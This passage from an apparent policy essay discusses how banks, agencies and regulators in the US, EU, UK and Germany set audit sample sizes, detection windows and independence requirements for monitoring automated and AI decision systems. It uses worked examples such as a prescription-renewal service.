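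The tiers do not specify sample sizes. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC assigns no fixed controls to any tier, though it suggests more frequent or more thorough audits for some consequential uses. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes thresholds and reporting that a bank may adapt to the likely consequences and the system's rate of change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) observes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

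Examiners can still put pressure on a bank by asking questions. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in October that the three agencies were asking banks how they monitor and approve the actions of AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut an agent down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

Under this arrangement, the bank chooses how much to monitor and the examiner asks it to explain why. This can suit very different uses, but the examiner needs some way to recognise a poor explanation. If a bank audits a random 20 of its 2,000 daily decisions, for example, the examiner should ask how large a fault this would catch and how soon. By the earlier calculation, a fault like the laboratory's could cause 300 wrong decisions before careful reviewers had a 95% chance of seeing one of them.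 The bank and the examiner can then discuss whether that is acceptable.

### What practitioners could not answer

A bank has little agreed practice to compare its answer with. In April and May 2025, a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from federal agencies, companies, universities and other groups. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' statements, along with passages from 87 papers, into gaps, barriers and open questions, and published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

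A common difficulty was the lack of *ground truth*, meaning reliable evidence of which answers are right. This evidence often arrives late, costs too much or never exists.

Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds", levels at which a change in performance would trigger a review or correction. But they asked whether anyone had established a baseline first. Some didn't know what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly.

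On timing, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wondered whether to check on a fixed schedule or after particular events, such as an update. Participants also did not agree on how to divide the work between people and machines. Human reviewers may not keep up with a fast-growing system, but participants were unsure how to combine human labels with an AI judge's verdicts.

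Rao and colleagues record these questions without recommending a sample size, threshold or interval. Their evidence shows what practitioners find difficult, but not how common each problem is. The organisers invited the participants to two of the workshops, and worked from notes because they made no recordings. The review of papers ended in June 2025. Their report focuses on generative AI, so it may overlook older experience with simpler decision rules.

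A random audit can supply the missing baseline. How often to check depends on how long a fault can be allowed to run undetected, and NIST's participants had no agreed authority for deciding that. They asked who should monitor, who should repair a fault and who could act on a finding.

### Duties in Europe and in the US government

The European Union's AI Act divides monitoring between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. High-risk uses include credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, under a monitoring plan proportionate to the risks. Under Article 26, the deployer monitors the system according to the provider's instructions and keeps its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system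 poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed guidance instead of a binding template.

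US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must monitor such systems continuously and plan when to reassess them. They must stop using a system that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

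When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires it to inform them and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. These rights help only people who realise that a decision is wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, has long advised organisations to check regularly that their systems work as intended, without specifying how often.

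| Rule | Who sets the frequency | Required sample | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | The bank | None | The bank considers changing the model |
| OCC framework | The bank, with questions from examiners | None | The bank may suspend the system and compensate customers |
| M-25-21 | The agency | None | The agency stops using a system that fails the minimum practices |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 72 | The provider, through its plan and instructions | None | The deployer suspends use and notifies others |
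| UK Act of 2025 | The organisation | None | A person can intervene if the individual asks |

None of these rules limits how long a company can take to detect a fault. The EU Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, usually 15 days, but they run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that took a year to notice a fault and then reported it in two weeks would meet the deadline. Such a deadline may discourage companies from looking for faults, since they only have to report incidents they know about.

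The six-month minimum for logs would be long enough for the kidney damage in the earlier example, but not for a fault like Robodebt's, which ran for more than four years.

### Rules that fix a sample

Some authorities specify how much checking is required. Utah's contract with Doctronic requires doctors to review 5–10% of renewals each month in its last phase, and the US food assistance program has long required states to review a random sample of cases.

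US rules for medical laboratories go further by requiring a second person to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that screening staff have judged negative. This check can find errors in cases that nobody has flagged. The sample must include some random cases and some from high-risk patients, and the laboratory may not release those results until the second examination is complete. If the laboratory re-examines 10% of negative smears and the second examiner recognises 80% of the missed abnormalities among them, the laboratory catches on average one in every 12 or 13 missed abnormalities (1 ÷ (0.10 × 0.8) = 12.5).

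A fixed minimum prevents a laboratory from cutting its checks to almost nothing when money is short, and an inspector can easily verify it. But it sets only the amount of work, so a laboratory could meet it with hurried examinations, just as states met the food-assistance requirement with biased reviews.

Section 88 of the German Fiscal Code allows tax offices to use automated risk management, provided officials fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases and the authorities regularly review the system. Parliament made random selection compulsory but left the administration to decide how many cases are sufficient.

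### Fixing the detection window instead

A regulator could instead fix the detection window and let each organisation decide how to meet it. For the renewal service, the requirement might be a 95% chance of catching the laboratory fault within 30 days. With same-day review, the number of random audits needed each day is about

3 / (p × s × T)

where p and s have the same meaning as before and T is the window in days. This gives 20 audits a day if the doctors recognise every error, and 25 if they miss one in five. If they need to see two cases before they recognise a fault, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the service needs 32 audits a day even with perfect reviewers.

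The service could meet the same requirement with a checker or with charts of incoming kidney results if those were cheaper, but it could no longer save money by letting faults run longer. The regulator could set a shorter detection window for the lithium patients than for the heating grants, which would avoid the waste of a uniform 5% sample.

The regulator would have to test whether the service catches faults within the window. It could plant ten harmless faults at random times. If the service catches 95% of faults within 30 days, as it claims, the chance of it missing three or more of the ten is about 1%, so that many misses would be strong evidence against the claim.

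A good result would be less conclusive, because a service might become better only at finding planted faults. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to improve it. The regulator also has to choose the size of fault that matters, and a fault half that size could take twice as long to catch without breaking the rule.

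### Who draws the sample and who sees the result

Even a well-chosen sample size gives a misleading result if the people who run the software can influence the audit. Suppose the renewal service's managers are allowed to replace any sampled case that has an incomplete record. These cases make up 10% of the sample but contain half of the wrong renewals. If the managers replace them all with complete cases, the measured error rate falls from 1% to about 0.56%, although every remaining verdict is correct.

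To prevent this, someone outside the managers' team should draw the sample after the day's decisions are final. A case with a missing record should stay in the sample and count as a failure until somebody finds the record. Financial auditors follow a similar rule when they cannot examine an item they have selected.

SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge" of models, which the Federal Reserve describes as critical analysis by people with enough expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about changes. The Federal Reserve does not require a separate department, and considers the rigour of a review more important than where the reviewer sits in the organisation. This makes independence affordable for small banks but harder for outsiders to verify. An examiner can easily see whether a reviewer reports to the head of lending, but it is harder to tell if the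 reviewer feels free to disagree with that person.

A bank's internal audit department assesses whether others have validated models rigorously, and generally does not repeat the validation itself. For the renewal service, an internal auditor might reread five of the doctors' 100 daily audits, or 150 a month. At an error rate of 1%, they would include only one or two wrong renewals. Even if the doctors were missing half of all errors, the auditor would see no missed error in almost half of all months. Rereading so few ordinary cases can hardly show whether the doctors are careful, so the auditor should also plant cases with known errors. The auditor can check directly whether the sample was random and whether anyone changed a verdict afterwards.

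A checker can also lack independence without anybody exerting pressure. The National Law Review warns that many software vendors build their products on AI models from other companies, so a bank may depend on a supplier it has no contract with. The bank might buy its decision software from one vendor and its checker from another without knowing that both use the same model.

The board should receive the audit results at the same time as the managers responsible for the software. If the managers receive them first, they may spend weeks disputing the verdicts that make them look bad. A regulator comparing organisations also needs the number of cases, how they were selected, and the dates when each fault began and was recognised. An error rate alone would not show how long patients had been at risk.

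Somebody who sees the results must be able to act on them. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework says that a reviewer may need the authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action, and enough time to use it. In the renewal service, the doctor on duty could be able to pause one laboratory's renewals, while pausing the whole service would require a senior doctor who does not report to its managers. A pause should not have to wait for the managers' consent. A doctor with no responsibility for patients' waiting times might pause too readily, so the service should also review unnecessary pauses.

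The same separation is useful after the repair. Legal 500 notes that the OCC's framework suggests banks identify everyone affected by a failure, assess the harm to each person and have the completed correction independently verified. For the laboratory fault, the verifier should compare the service's list of affected renewals with the laboratory's own record of the tests it reported, because a team working from the service's log could not notice if the log left out some patients.
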